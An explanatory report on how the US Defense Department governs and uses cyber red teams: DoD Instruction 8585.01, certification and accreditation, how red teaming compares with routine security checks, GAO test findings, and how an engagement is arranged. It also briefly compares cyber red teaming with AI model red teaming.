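# Red teaming of cyber and AI systems in the US Department of Defense

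## Who the Defense Department's red teams are and what governs them

A red team attacks its own side's systems, with permission, as a real opponent would. In the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War in its own documents since late 2025, cyber red teams attack military networks and the systems on them. A team looks for a way in, tries to stay hidden, moves from one machine to the next and shows what an enemy could do with that access.

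Adversary emulation means attacking with the methods, skill and goals of a particular real opponent. An authorizing official, the person who accepts the risk of operating a system, must approve the team's access to it. Rules of engagement limit what the team may attack, how and when. Trusted agents are people in the tested organization who are told about the operation in confidence, so that they can coordinate it without warning the defenders.

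Organizations attack their own systems because routine testing covers the problems they already know about. It compares a system with a list or a specification, and an enemy may try something that isn't on it. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees realistic testing of military systems and reports to Congress every year. According to the office, relatively simple cyberattacks over radio frequencies caused critical mission disruptions in fiscal 2023. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E judged whether 12 systems could survive attack. Six could, two could in part and four could not, mostly because of cyber vulnerabilities. The sample is small, and the tally partly reflects where testers look, because among threats other than physical weapons the office tests against cyberattack most often.

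### Command red teams and AI red teams

Two other practices share the name, and the confusion is more than verbal, because each looks for a different kind of failure.

A command red team does not try to break into systems the way a cyber red team does, but in a cell on a commander's staff challenges the assumptions in a plan before anyone acts on it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended such teams in a 2016 doctrine note. Secrecy News' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations* (2016) summarized the note as a call for independent experts to critique operations during planning. The teams are meant to counter groupthink, complacency and the assumption that the enemy reasons as the planners do.

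*Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* (Gerber, 2026) describes a case involving the red team at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East. In 2013 the command's plans assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after the international mission ended, and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. The red team disputed both assumptions. Planners acknowledged the alternatives, but they had no process for writing contingency plans that nobody had ordered and were not required to show the alternatives to decision-makers. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024.

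Gerber, who served on that team, also distinguishes its work from wargaming. A wargame tests a plan against an adversary's possible moves. A plan can do well in a wargame even if it rests on a false belief about supplies or an ally's strength, and a command red team is supposed to catch such beliefs.

These staff teams have been in decline. The Army founded a school for them in 2004 and closed it in 2021, and many commands kept only "red cells" that play the enemy. Oren (2026) reports in *Maximize Your Returns* that a September 2024 query of the Army's personnel structure found 235 red-team positions across the active Army, the National Guard and the Reserve. Both writers argue for a revival, so their view of the benefits calls for some caution, but the closure and the head count don't depend on that view.

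In commercial use, AI red teaming means feeding a model inputs until it produces something harmful, false or forbidden. The practice took its name from security work but has developed largely separately from it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compared 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers described planning before an engagement, scanning for weaknesses or exploiting ordinary software. Published papers are an imperfect guide to military teams, which do much of their work in secret, but a gap this complete is hard to explain by secrecy alone.

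*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes a related complaint, that current practice concentrates on how models behave and neglects how they work inside applications and affect the world outside. Sinha and colleagues want AI red teaming to become a specialty within cyber red teaming. They argue that attackers take the weakest route into a system, whether it runs through the model or the software around it. Opponents argue that AI is fundamentally different from software, and that fitting it into cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure while the technology is changing fast. The argument about attackers seems right, but it is less useful for failures that occur without an attacker.

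That limit matters for an AI decision-support system, meaning software that uses AI to analyze information, nominate targets or rank courses of action for a human who decides. An intruder can tamper with such a system, but it can also produce bad recommendations without interference. The human may then accept them without enough checking, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. All three kinds of red team therefore have reason to examine the system. Gerber argues for using the command red team because AI in planning can encode biases from its training data and produce confident outputs from assumptions that no one has validated.

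### What the Instruction asks of a cyber red team

Of the three practices, cyber red teaming has the most formal rules in the department. They are in DoD Instruction 8585.01, *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (the "Instruction"), which took effect on January 11, 2024. Under the Instruction, a red team's purpose is to "emulate a potential adversary's exploitations or attack capabilities" against a particular mission or capability, and to highlight vulnerabilities and "demonstrate operational impact" so that the department can improve its operations in cyberspace and the security of its networks.

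The most important words here are "mission" and "impact." Suppose a scan finds an unpatched server at an air base and lists it among perhaps thousands of other findings. A red team would go on to exploit the same server and might show the commander how the flaw could affect the base's mission, for example by letting an enemy change the flight schedule.

The Instruction covers ordinary internet traffic, radio links, industrial control systems, weapons systems and the devices that pass data between networks of different classification. It does not mention artificial intelligence. An AI decision-support system on a military network would presumably still count as a system that a red team may attack, but the Instruction contains no guidance on attacking the AI part.

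Formally, cyber red teams are a specialized type of cyber assessment team, which is any authorized group of military, civilian or contractor personnel that tests, assesses, inspects or helps to train on the department's networks. Grouping these teams together is practical because any of them may do things on a network that look like a real intrusion. Each team needs an authorizing official's permission for each event and must report its activity so that defenders can tell it from an enemy's.

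A red team differs from others in the category in that it acts as the adversary, whether it is testing a system still in development, assessing a live network or serving as the opponent in an exercise. It also differs in that it may operate across the boundaries of the department's networks, so it needs its own approvals. Red teams often work in secret, but they can work openly alongside a system's owners when testing a system that the department is still acquiring.

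### Who does what

The Department of Defense divides the work among a good many offices. These matter most to a red team:

| Office | Main duties toward cyber red teams |
|---|---|
| Chief Information Officer | Sets policy, rules on disputes over certification, and collects figures on the teams' capacity and on requests they could not meet |
| National Security Agency | Sets the certification standards and evaluates teams against them |
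| US Cyber Command | Accredits the teams, tracks their operations and oversees the reporting of findings |
| Operational test office | Oversees cybersecurity tests of designated programs and arranges red-team support for assessments of the commands |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Builds profiles of real adversaries for the teams to copy |
| Military services and defense agencies with teams | Own, fund, train and equip them |

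The National Security Agency certifies a red team if it judges that the team can imitate an adversary competently and with little risk to the network. Cyber Command then decides whether to accredit the team, which authorizes it to operate. An accredited team still needs the agreement of a system's authorizing official before it can access that system.

The arrangement centralizes the power to set standards but leaves the people and most of the money with the services. A service with a fully approved team can therefore still choose to spend its budget on something else. The annual count of unmet requests is meant to inform those budgets, and it suggests that the drafters expected more requests than the teams could meet. After fiscal 2023, the operational test office had already reported that it needed more red-team resources for its own work, to emulate advanced adversaries as commands made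 their exercises more realistic.

The test office has since shrunk. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered it to cut staff and drop any functions that the law does not require. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tracked the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Civilian positions fell from 89 in May to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The Cyber Assessment Program, the part of the office that runs cyber assessments with the commands, went from ten positions to five and then back up to nine, a smaller net loss than most of the office had. The number of programs under the office's oversight dropped from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, though GAO found that several factors contributed to the drop.

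### Some actual teams

The DoD Office of Inspector General, the department's internal auditor, counted ten approved cyber red teams as of September 2019. The Army and the Navy have long had teams, and the Coast Guard joined them in 2024. The Instruction covers the Coast Guard even though the service is normally part of the Department of Homeland Security.

*Coast Guard cyber team moves up to the big leagues* (Murray, 2024) describes how the Coast Guard built a certified red team. The service approved the team in 2021, several years after it had set up a blue team, the usual name for network defenders. The red team had about ten people, and an Army red team mentored it. Members had to learn how to build malware that security tools would not detect and how to move quietly through a network, and they taught one another much of this. The team won certification on March 30, 2024, less than three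 years after it began, while the larger Army and Navy teams had taken more than five. The article is celebratory and comes from the Coast Guard's own news site, but its dates show that even a quick, motivated team needed nearly three years, so the department cannot create more red teams at short notice.

The Army Acquisition Red Team tested new Army and defense technologies against realistic threats in fiscal 2025 and supported longer-running operations at the combatant commands. The fiscal 2026 budget removed its funding, according to HigherGov's *Assessments and Evaluations Cyber Vulnerabilities*, a commercial summary of Army budget documents. The summary covers only one budget line, so the team may have had other funding.

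The board in charge of the Defense Department's cyber workforce approved "Red Team Specialist" as a work role on April 29, 2025, according to the department's *DCWF Readiness Bulletin*. Until then, the department's catalog of cyber jobs had no role by that name.

### How the Instruction came about

Before 2024, the main policy governing the red teams was Joint Chiefs instruction 6510.05, dated May 15, 2018. A 2013 manual covered certification and accreditation.

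Two reviews exposed weaknesses in this arrangement, and the department cites both in the Instruction as the source of the gaps it wanted to close. The first was an Inspector General's audit in March 2020. As Nextgov reported in *Pentagon’s cyber red teams get clearer roles, governance*, the auditors found that no organization was responsible for ensuring that the vulnerabilities the red teams uncovered were dealt with. The department also had no common way to decide which missions came first. Each part of the department staffed and trained its own teams, built its own tools and set its own priorities. The second review, a December 2020 report to Congress, compared the teams' capabilities and capacity with the demand for them.

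Defense One's *Stop Hiding Vulnerabilities Found By Red Teams, Joint Staff to Tell Military* (2020) reported that the Joint Staff, responding to the audit, had promised to revise 6510.05 to cover what happens to vulnerabilities after a red team finds them. Nearly four years later, the Instruction still lists the May 2018 edition among its references, so the revision seems never to have appeared. The Chief Information Officer provided the remedy instead, through the Instruction, which overrides any conflicting guidance from the Joint Chiefs. The Joint Staff cancelled 6510.05 in June 2024.

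In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2024, Congress asked for another review of the red teams, along with a plan. The operational test office lists that task as complete.

The Instruction remains in force. In early September 2026, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Instructions*, showed it with its original date and no amendments. It requires red teams to report their activity under the orders of the Joint Force Headquarters that defends the department's networks, which it calls "JFHQ-DoDIN". The Secretary of Defense renamed that headquarters the DoD Cyber Defense Command on May 28, 2025, so a red team planning an operation now deals with it under that name. The change also raised the headquarters' standing within Cyber Command (Mavica, 2026, *JFHQ-DODIN elevated to subordinate unified command; renamed DoD Cyber Defense Command*).

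## How red teaming differs from routine testing

A new system usually has to pass several security checks before a military unit depends on it, and more follow once it is in service. Testers compare the system with a checklist in some of these checks and attack it in the more demanding ones.

The network belongs to a supply depot, and squadrons use it to order aircraft parts. It has three weaknesses:

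- A spare network socket in the warehouse is live. A visitor could plug a device into it, but the device could not log in to anything without a password.
- The ordering system sends passwords unencrypted. Only a machine inside the depot could pick them up, and only staff have machines there.
- A supervisor can change an order after approval without a second signature. The depot has four supervisors and trusts them all.

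Each weakness looks minor, and each excuse is sound by itself, but the excuses depend on one another. The socket is harmless as long as passwords stay secret, and the unencrypted passwords are harmless as long as strangers stay off the network. An intruder dressed as a delivery driver could plug a small device into the socket, wait for a supervisor to log in, copy the password and reduce an order from 400 brake assemblies to 40.

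### Five checks on one network

A security control is a safeguard, such as a firewall or a limit on what each user may open. The department chooses and checks controls through the Risk Management Framework, which has six steps according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). Staff categorize the system, select controls, put them in place and assess them. An authorizing official then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and staff monitor the controls from then on. Everyone involved knows about the control assessment and can prepare for it.

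A routine assessment can confirm that security controls exist without showing that they work together. Suppose an assessor at a depot finds a password on every account, encryption on every link that leaves the building and a rule about who may change an order. The assessor records three weaknesses as low risks, and an official authorizes the network. GAO described a real system that limited each user's access by role but did not encrypt its internal traffic, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it.

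Contractors also have a reason to do no more than the paperwork for an authorization to operate. Slides from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA, 2021) describe this authorization as the main focus of contracts for testing during development.

A vulnerability scan is mostly automatic. A program checks each machine for flaws listed in a database, such as missing software updates. Administrators know about the scan and often run it themselves, and they pass if no serious known flaw remains open. The depot passes because its machines are up to date. No database lists a supervisor's power to change orders as a flaw, because the depot intended supervisors to have it. Flaws that a scan does find can also take a long time to fix. Officials in one weapon program told GAO that they were supposed to install updates within 21 days, but fully testing an update could take months.

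Network inspectors look at a working site and the people who run it. They compare settings, records and procedures with the department's rules, and the site usually knows they are coming. A good inspector may well notice the live socket, which would count against the depot but probably not enough to fail it. The inspector would have no reason to connect the socket with how the ordering system handles passwords.

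The two remaining checks belong to operational testing, in which testers try a system under realistic conditions. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) lists them as the last two of six phases of cyber testing. In a cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment, the system's owners help the testers look for weaknesses, which the testers then try to exploit. Competent testers would have a fair chance of finding the way to the depot's supply orders, because they can combine weaknesses. But the staff know the testers are there, so nobody learns whether the depot would notice a real intruder.

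In an adversarial assessment, a team plays the enemy against a unit that has the system and has trained on it. Evaluators record the effects on the unit's missions and how well its defenders cope. On a live network, the Department of Defense allows only trusted agents to know what the team is doing.

A system can pass even if an intruder gets in. The Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force (OPTEVFOR) has its own red team. Under OPTEVFOR's *Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook* (2025), evaluators judge whether a system can prevent an attack, mitigate one that gets through and recover well enough to complete the mission. OPTEVFOR lists a fourth ability, adapting to new threats over time, but does not expect it to affect the tests.

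The red team changes the quantity on the depot's order and waits. If a clerk questions the new quantity and restores the old one within the hour, the depot may do fairly well, even though the red team got in. The depot has done badly if no one notices the change until 360 brake assemblies fail to arrive at the squadron.

| Check | Question | Who knows | What counts as passing | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
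| Control assessment | Are the required safeguards in place? | Owners, operators and assessors | An authorizing official accepts the remaining risk | Whether the safeguards work together |
| Vulnerability scan | Does any machine have a known flaw? | Administrators | No serious known flaw remains open | Flaws in no database, and misuse of normal functions |
| Network inspection | Does the site follow the rules? | Usually the whole site | The site meets the inspectors' standard | What an intruder could do with several small lapses |
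| Cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment | Which weaknesses can testers find and exploit? | Owners and operators, who help | No general pass mark; the owners get findings to fix | Whether defenders would notice a real attack |
| Adversarial assessment | Can the unit still do its job under attack? | On a live network, only trusted agents | The unit stops the attack, or limits it and recovers in time | Ways in that the team did not try |

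The tests are less neatly ordered in practice than in the table. According to *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*, from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, every system needs cyber testing during development, and systems already in service need it if their software, hardware or mission changes. These tests cover some of what an adversarial assessment covers, including whether the system can detect an attack, report it and recover. One of the six phases that GAO lists is an adversarial test during development. The results are supposed to inform the control assessment and the authorizing official's decision, so an official who reads them should have more than a checklist to rely on.

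### What a red team looks for

The depot's problem is called vulnerability chaining, which means using several weaknesses together to mount a more serious attack than any of them would allow alone. Assessors rate findings one at a time, partly because there are too many combinations to check. If the depot has 30 minor findings on file, they form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. An attacker doesn't have to check them all, because each successful step narrows down what to try next.

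Red teams also test whether defenders notice an attack. GAO reported many cases in which they did not. One test team worked for several weeks without being detected, and another went undetected even though it was deliberately noisy. On one system, the intrusion alarm detected the testers, but it was always red and the operators had stopped paying attention to it. An assessor using a checklist could have marked that alarm as present and working. When a team rebooted a different system to imitate an attack, its operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal.

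Detection does not help much if the response is poor. In one test, the operators spotted the testers and tried to block them, but the testers easily got around it. In another, the operators needed outside help to restore the system.

The Department of Defense requires a red team to report the effect on the mission, along with the vulnerabilities it found and the methods it used. At the depot, for example, a live socket could keep aircraft on the ground. Effects can also spread from one system to others. In 2018 GAO found that the department tested mainly for vulnerabilities in single systems and had only begun to examine how an attack on one could disrupt a whole mission.

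Unwritten assumptions are the hardest things to find with a list. The depot's designers assumed that only staff would be on the network, but this never became a requirement, so routine testers have no reason to check it. An attacker might get into a weapon without a direct internet connection, through a radio or radar receiver or a USB device that someone carries in. But several program officials told GAO that weapons were safer than other systems because they typically had no such connection.

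For years, many weapon programs had no high-level cybersecurity requirements. Test officials recalled that before about 2014, program offices cited this as a reason to avoid cybersecurity assessments, arguing that testers had nothing to evaluate.

### Why random tests miss what an opponent seeks

Suppose that one input in 100,000 makes a system fail, and that testers try 10,000 inputs at random. The chance that none of them triggers the failure is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90.5%, so the testers have about a 9.5% chance of seeing it even once. They would need about 300,000 inputs to raise that chance to 95%.

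A failure that random testing rarely triggers may not matter much if inputs also arrive at random once the system is in service, because a system that works 99.999% of the time is good enough for many purposes. But an opponent who finds an input that triggers the failure can use it to make the system fail at will, so the 99.999% figure no longer applies.

An opponent may also find the trigger in far fewer attempts than blind guessing would take. Suppose the trigger is a five-digit code, one of 100,000 possibilities. Someone who guesses at random, without repeating a guess, will need about 50,000 attempts on average. But if the system takes slightly longer to reject a code when more of its opening digits are right, an opponent who measures the delay can work out the code one digit at a time, in at most 50 attempts. Real attackers get comparable help from manuals, error messages and even security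 updates. GAO points out that when a software company announces an update, it also reveals a weakness that attackers can exploit on any machine that hasn't installed it.

The comparison has limits. If there are no clues to the trigger, an opponent has no advantage over a tester who makes the same number of guesses. Good testers also don't rely on random inputs alone. They try extreme values and inputs that caused trouble before. But these are still cases that somebody thought of, as are the problems in a benchmark, a standard set used to test AI models.

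### What GAO found in 2018, and since

GAO's 2018 study is probably still the best public evidence of what happens when testers attack American weapon systems. GAO read reports of cybersecurity tests held between 2012 and 2017, choosing at least one program from each service and several types of system. It also interviewed officials from the military test organizations, the National Security Agency and nine program offices, which were not chosen at random. GAO did not name the systems, because their vulnerabilities are classified.

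Nearly every major program that went through operational testing in those years had cyber vulnerabilities serious enough to threaten its mission. In one test, two people got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. One team copied 100 gigabytes of data, and another made users' screens display a message to insert two quarters to continue. The testers used basic to moderately advanced tools. In several cases the owners had never changed the default password on commercial or open-source software, so the testers looked it up online.

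The owners already knew about some of the flaws. One program had fixed only one of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same vulnerabilities again to take control of the system. Program officials said they had identified a solution and blamed contractor error for the failure to carry it out.

These are individual examples, and GAO does not report how long a typical break-in took. Some systems did better than others. One kept out remote attackers, though not insiders or people with physical access. A test official also objected to timing such attacks, because the difference between hours and days to get a password matters little to an enemy with months or years to spend. All the programs were still in development, so they had a chance to fix the flaws before the systems entered service.

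Many program officials believed their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a cybersecurity assessment. Officials at one defense agency had no test results to support their confidence and instead listed the controls they had installed. Others called the tests unrealistic because the testers had more information and access than an enemy would. The test organizations and the National Security Agency rejected this criticism, saying that a real enemy does not face a tester's limits on time and money and that the extra information helps a team imitate a more capable enemy.

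The testers' reply seems right for a foreign intelligence service, which can spend months learning how a system works. It is less convincing for a casual intruder. When a well-briefed team's attack succeeds, the system's owners learn that such an attack is possible, but they learn much less about how likely it is.

GAO's later work has focused more on the conditions for good testing than on test results. Defense Daily's *Cyber Security Requirements In Weapon System Contracts A Work In Progress* describes a follow-up a few years later that found some progress, but also found that cybersecurity requirements were missing or unclear in the contracts of the programs GAO reviewed. A contractor has little reason to build in protection that the contract doesn't mention. In December 2025, GAO reported that the department's test policies did not fully reflect good practices such as involving testers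 early. The gap was widest for the two types of program that account for most weapons spending.

One of those types, the "middle tier," is a faster route for programs that aim to finish within five years. As of February 2026, DOT&E oversaw only 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. DOT&E staff warned that the services could use such routes to avoid legally required operational tests. The office would have struggled to take on many more programs, since GAO found that the staff who remained after the 2025 cuts had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs.

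Two recent programs to upgrade the B-52 bomber, one for its engines and one for its radar, planned to hold cybersecurity tests after production had started, although the department's guidance at the time placed those tests in development. GAO warned that flaws are harder to fix that late because little time or money remains before the aircraft enter service. The engine program's officials defended their production strategy as a balance between risk and urgency.

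None of these reports repeats the 2018 review of test results, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether American weapons have become harder to break into. DOT&E's count for fiscal 2025, in which four of 12 systems could not survive attack, suggests that the problem persists, but the count and the 2018 review are too different to show a trend.

### The case against relying on red teams

A red team tries a few ways into a system and can report only on those. Most of the tests that GAO reviewed in its 2018 study lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had just 41 hours with its system. With so little time, testers look for the easiest way in and leave other vulnerabilities undiscovered. Some parts of a system may also be off limits. One weapon depended on its contractor's corporate network, which the testers had no permission to attack. The tests also tended to leave out industrial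 control systems, and none covered counterfeit parts.

The result also depends on who is on the team. A strong team might break into a network that a weak one fails to breach. Test officials told GAO that people tended to leave for the private sector once they had gained experience, because it paid far more. The most skilled could earn upwards of $200,000 to $250,000 a year, according to a 2014 estimate by the research organization RAND. Even a strong team makes too few attempts to support a precise estimate of how often attacks would succeed.

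So a red team can prove that a network is insecure by altering a single supply order, but it cannot certify that a network is secure. The depot's clean control assessment is weak evidence against such a finding. If the red team had failed to change the order, the depot would have had some reassurance, but it still wouldn't know whether the team had missed something.

The usual view is that red teams should supplement broader checks, not replace them. DOT&E argued this in its fiscal 2004 report, in a section titled *Information Assurance (IA) and Interoperability Evaluations During Combatant Command and Service Exercises*. The section describes a cycle in which a blue team looks for vulnerabilities, a green team trains and assists the staff, and a red team attacks. DOT&E considered the full cycle more comprehensive than any other approach. The office has a stake in such assessments, but its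 argument is sound. A scan of a depot's network reaches every machine, including many that a red team would never touch, while a red team can show which of the findings rated minor are in fact serious.

### When not to send a red team

Red teams are scarce, so a badly timed engagement may tie up one that another unit needed. Before retesting a system, OPTEVFOR considers whether the program has made changes to correct the earlier problems, whether other changes have opened new ways in and whether new threats have appeared. If none of these has happened, another test may be unnecessary. A program can't escape a bad result this way, because a verdict of "Not Cyber Survivable" carries forward. OPTEVFOR may also skip a separate test of an application if it runs in an already tested environment and adds no new way in.

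It can also be too early to use a red team. If a system is incomplete or its design is about to change radically, attacking it will reveal little about the version that a unit will use. OPTEVFOR suggests instead a tabletop exercise, in which participants work through possible attacks on the design, but warns against treating this as a substitute for a real test.

The Department of Defense, however, wants acquisition programs to introduce red teams as early as possible. The two positions are compatible if the red team starts by advising. Red teamers can question a design long before there is anything to attack, and a program that waits for the finished product may not be tested until after production has begun, as with the B-52 upgrades. For software that changes constantly, OPTEVFOR suggests a full test of the first version in service, then tests scaled to the size of each later change.

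A red team engagement is wasteful if a cheaper check would find the same problems. If a red team gets in with a default password, a scan could have found that password. Attacking a program that has left 19 of 20 known vulnerabilities open is also wasteful, because those weaknesses have already been found. An attack might still persuade a commander who has ignored the written findings, but it is an expensive way to do so.

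Some systems are also too fragile to attack while people depend on them. GAO found cases in which a simple scan shut down parts of a system, and testers had to stop one test for safety reasons after a scan. Owners of such systems may do better to start with a laboratory copy. However, OPTEVFOR accepts test equipment outside the operational environment only after exhausting the options for testing in that environment.

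## Arranging an engagement: role, authority and rules

Suppose a program office is replacing the ordering systems at six supply depots with a single system in a commercial cloud. It wants a red team to attack the new system before any depot depends on it. The office first has to decide what kind of engagement it wants and find a team that is allowed to carry it out. It then needs permission from everyone whose equipment the team may touch, and an agreement on limits. The Instruction covers most of these steps, though not in the order a client meets them.

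### Choosing the role

Red teams work in three roles. An acquisition tester works with a test organization or the program office to attack a system the department is still developing or buying. An operational vulnerability assessor attacks a live network. An opposing-force aggressor plays the enemy in a training exercise. Every team must perform all three roles unless the Chief Information Officer grants a waiver, so in principle a client can ask any team for any of them.

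| | Acquisition tester | Operational vulnerability assessor | Opposing-force aggressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | A system in development or acquisition, under conditions like those of real use | A live operational network | A training exercise |
| Who is told | The system's owners may know and take part | Only trusted agents | The staff who control the exercise |
| Who controls the pace | The test organization or program office, through the test plan | Mostly the team, within its rules of engagement | The staff who control the exercise |
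| What the client learns | Whether an attacker could use the system's weaknesses to disrupt a mission | How the network and its defenders cope with an attack they do not expect | How units perform when an enemy interferes, and what they need to practice |

The Department of Defense specifies the pace only for exercises. The other two entries in that row are inferences from the arrangements. In an exercise, the controllers match the attack to the units in training and decide whether the team may disrupt operations. They may hold the team back, because shutting everything down on the first morning would teach those units very little. A successful exercise is therefore weak evidence that the network is hard to break into.

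The roles also overlap. An assessor can work for a program office if the system under test runs on a live network, and a tester may work openly but doesn't have to.

The program office in the example chooses a tester because nobody depends on the new system yet, so the team can break things and the developers can fix them. The developers will watch for the first week. For the next two weeks the team will work without the defenders' knowledge, because the office also wants to find out whether the defenders would notice an intruder. An assessor would make more sense a year later, once all six depots use the system. A command that wanted to practice operating without its ordering system would ask for an aggressor.

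### Certification and accreditation

The office must use a red team that the National Security Agency (NSA) has certified and Cyber Command has accredited. The two approvals cover different things.

Certification concerns competence and safety. A service or agency nominates its team for examination by the NSA. Murray describes how this worked for the Coast Guard's team, which received interim authority to operate from the NSA in May 2023. The team then had to complete three operations while a mentor from a certified team observed, and it completed four in nine months on top of its regular work. In late February 2024, the examiners spent three and a half days at its offices. They reviewed its records and had it break into a network, keep its access and move to other systems in the same organization undetected, questioning the team along the way.

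Accreditation authorizes a red team to operate across the boundaries of the department's networks. The NSA makes a recommendation, and Cyber Command decides. An accredited team must tell Cyber Command about significant changes in its personnel, presumably because losing skilled operators could make it less capable than it was when it passed. The Coast Guard team had its full status about a month after the examiners arrived, so at least in that case Cyber Command's decision added little delay.

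Red teams need approval from both the NSA and Cyber Command because their work can cross boundaries between networks. The department's network is made up of many networks run by different services and agencies, with controlled crossing points between them. An enemy who got into a depot's network would try to cross into connected networks, and a red team that had to stop at the boundary couldn't show where that led. But a team that crosses the boundary also creates risk for networks whose owners never asked for a test. The NSA can judge whether a team is skilled enough to do this safely, while Cyber Command tracks operations across all the networks and can see whether two of them will conflict. A team working on another service's network also needs Cyber Command's explicit authorization.

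The status of the older rules is less clear. The Instruction still lists the Joint Chiefs' 2013 manual on certification and accreditation (6510.03) as a reference. *CJCS Notices*, a public list from the Joint Chiefs last updated in February 2025, records the cancellation of the companion instruction, 6510.05, but not of the manual. The manual was therefore probably still in force then, but it matters little because the Instruction takes precedence and the NSA now certifies teams under a separate handbook and scoring metrics. Part of the older arrangement is also out of date. *Tackling DoD Red Team Deficiencies* (2017) noted that accreditation then came from US Strategic Command, whereas it now comes from Cyber Command. A client should therefore ask for proof of current Cyber Command accreditation rather than rely on the manual.

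Both approvals apply to a team as a whole and don't establish how good each member is. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Better Reporting and Certification Processes Can Improve Red Teams' Effectiveness* (2012) criticized the NSA and Strategic Command for leaving members' proficiency, training and personal certifications out of their reviews. Under the Instruction, Cyber Command and the NSA must set minimum training standards for operators, and the NSA must set standards for outsiders who reinforce a certified team.

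The Red Team Specialist work role, which the Department of Defense approved in April 2025, should help too. A work role lets personnel offices identify the people who do a job and set qualifications for them. This one is number 551, and guidance for implementing it followed in October, according to the Department of War's *DoD 8140 Readiness Bulletin* (2025). Slides from AFCEA (2026), an association for military communications and electronics, place it in the "cyber effects" group with exploitation analysts and cyberspace operators, while vulnerability assessment analysts are in the cybersecurity group. The department therefore classes red teamers with its attackers, which seems right given their work. Its September 2025 list of approved degrees, courses and certificates does not apply to them, because that list leaves out the effects group. The department seems to want to keep track of its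 red teamers, but it may not yet have settled what they must know.

### Permission to attack

Even an accredited team needs an authorizing official's permission for each event, so permission for a test in March does not cover a return visit in June.

Authorizing officials can approve tests only on their own systems. In the example, one official is responsible for the new ordering system and another for the network at the first depot to use it. An intruder could well start at the depot, steal a clerk's password and use it to log in to the ordering system. If the program office wants the team to try this, both officials must agree. The department also requires the commanders who run its main internet access points to let red teams through, so that a team doesn't have to negotiate each crossing from scratch.

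When a system runs in a commercial cloud, a company owns the servers, and other customers may have data on the same machines. No authorizing official can consent to red teaming on the company's behalf, so the program office has to get that consent in the contract.

As first issued, the Department of Defense's memo *DoD Cybersecurity Activities Performed for Cloud Service Offerings* (2024) requires every cloud contract to provide for independent testing that represents a real threat, by a certified and accredited red team. The contract must describe the accreditation boundary, meaning the equipment and software that the government's authorization covers. It must also include licensing terms for security work, presumably because an ordinary software license could forbid some of what testers do, and specify how the cloud provider notifies the government's defenders of an incident. The department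 originally planned to fold the memo into permanent policy within a year. It has instead extended the memo, most recently on May 7, 2026, and the Department of War's *Directive-Type Memorandums* gives the expiry date as February 27, 2028.

Read literally, the testing requirement calls for a red-team attack on every cloud service the department buys, which is more than the teams could hope to manage. Elsewhere in the memo, the department lets the mission owner (the organization that relies on the service), the program manager and the authorizing official identify which outside assessments the mission owner needs. In practice, the contract clause probably works more like an option. The office may not get a red team in a given year, but if it does, the company can't refuse to let the team in.

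Commercial testers can do much of the remaining work. A company may scan for vulnerabilities, look for signs of an earlier intrusion or carry out a penetration test, which is a controlled attempt to breach a system's defenses. The company needs the mission owner's written approval, and the mission owner must pass the details to the headquarters that defends the department's networks. A company may not carry out a red-team operation, even when the data is unclassified. Individual contractors may still serve on a military red team, as two did on the Coast Guard's team.

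The program office writes the red team into the cloud contract before signing, when the office has the most bargaining power. It also pays a company for a penetration test a month before the red team starts, to clear out the easy findings.

### Booking a team

A client can book a red team directly if the work won't overlap with that of the cyber mission force, Cyber Command's own operational units. Clients can often book tests of new systems this way. If the work might overlap, the client sends a request to Cyber Command, which has the DoD Cyber Defense Command find a team.

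The distinction matters because two skilled groups working covertly on the same network can seriously harm each other's work. If a Cyber Command unit were tracking a real intruder through the depot's machines, a red team's activity on those machines could obscure the evidence.

When a client books a red team directly, the service that owns the team must still coordinate the operation with Cyber Command. A designated acquisition office does this for tests of new systems, and the service's cyber commander does it for training and assessments. Exercises also involve the combatant commands, which run operations in each region. They request aggressors through the joint training system and sit on the boards that approve red-team missions in their areas.

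The program office books directly because it wants one test of one system. Before settling the dates, it asks whether Cyber Command expects to have its own units on the depot's network that month. If so, the office takes the other route, though this will probably be slower. If no team is free, the office should make sure that its service counts the request as unmet. The Department of Defense collects those figures every July, and they will not include a request that the client has withdrawn.

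### Approving the tools

A red team's tools include malware, which can crash a server or let other attackers in if it is badly written. New software on a military network normally needs its own authorization. If red teams had to get one for each network, they would wait a long time and have to describe their methods to the organization they were trying to surprise.

Under the Instruction, Cyber Command works with the Joint Chiefs, the operational test office and the services that own red teams to develop a standard process for building tools. A department-wide risk committee oversees the process. An accredited team can then use its tool kit on any of the department's networks without a separate authorization. The service that owns the team must keep the evidence behind each kit and show it to Cyber Command or the operational test office on request.

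This is a sensible bargain, but it serves the authorizing official least well, because the official accepts the risk of letting the tools in but has no express right to see the evidence. An official who is uneasy about a tool can still withhold permission for the event or ask for limits on the tool's use. In the example, the official for the ordering system might accept the standard kit but ask the team to try any program written specially for this test on a spare copy of the system first. For especially sensitive systems, the service must work out with Cyber Command what protection they need, so that the kit meets that requirement.

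### Choosing trusted agents

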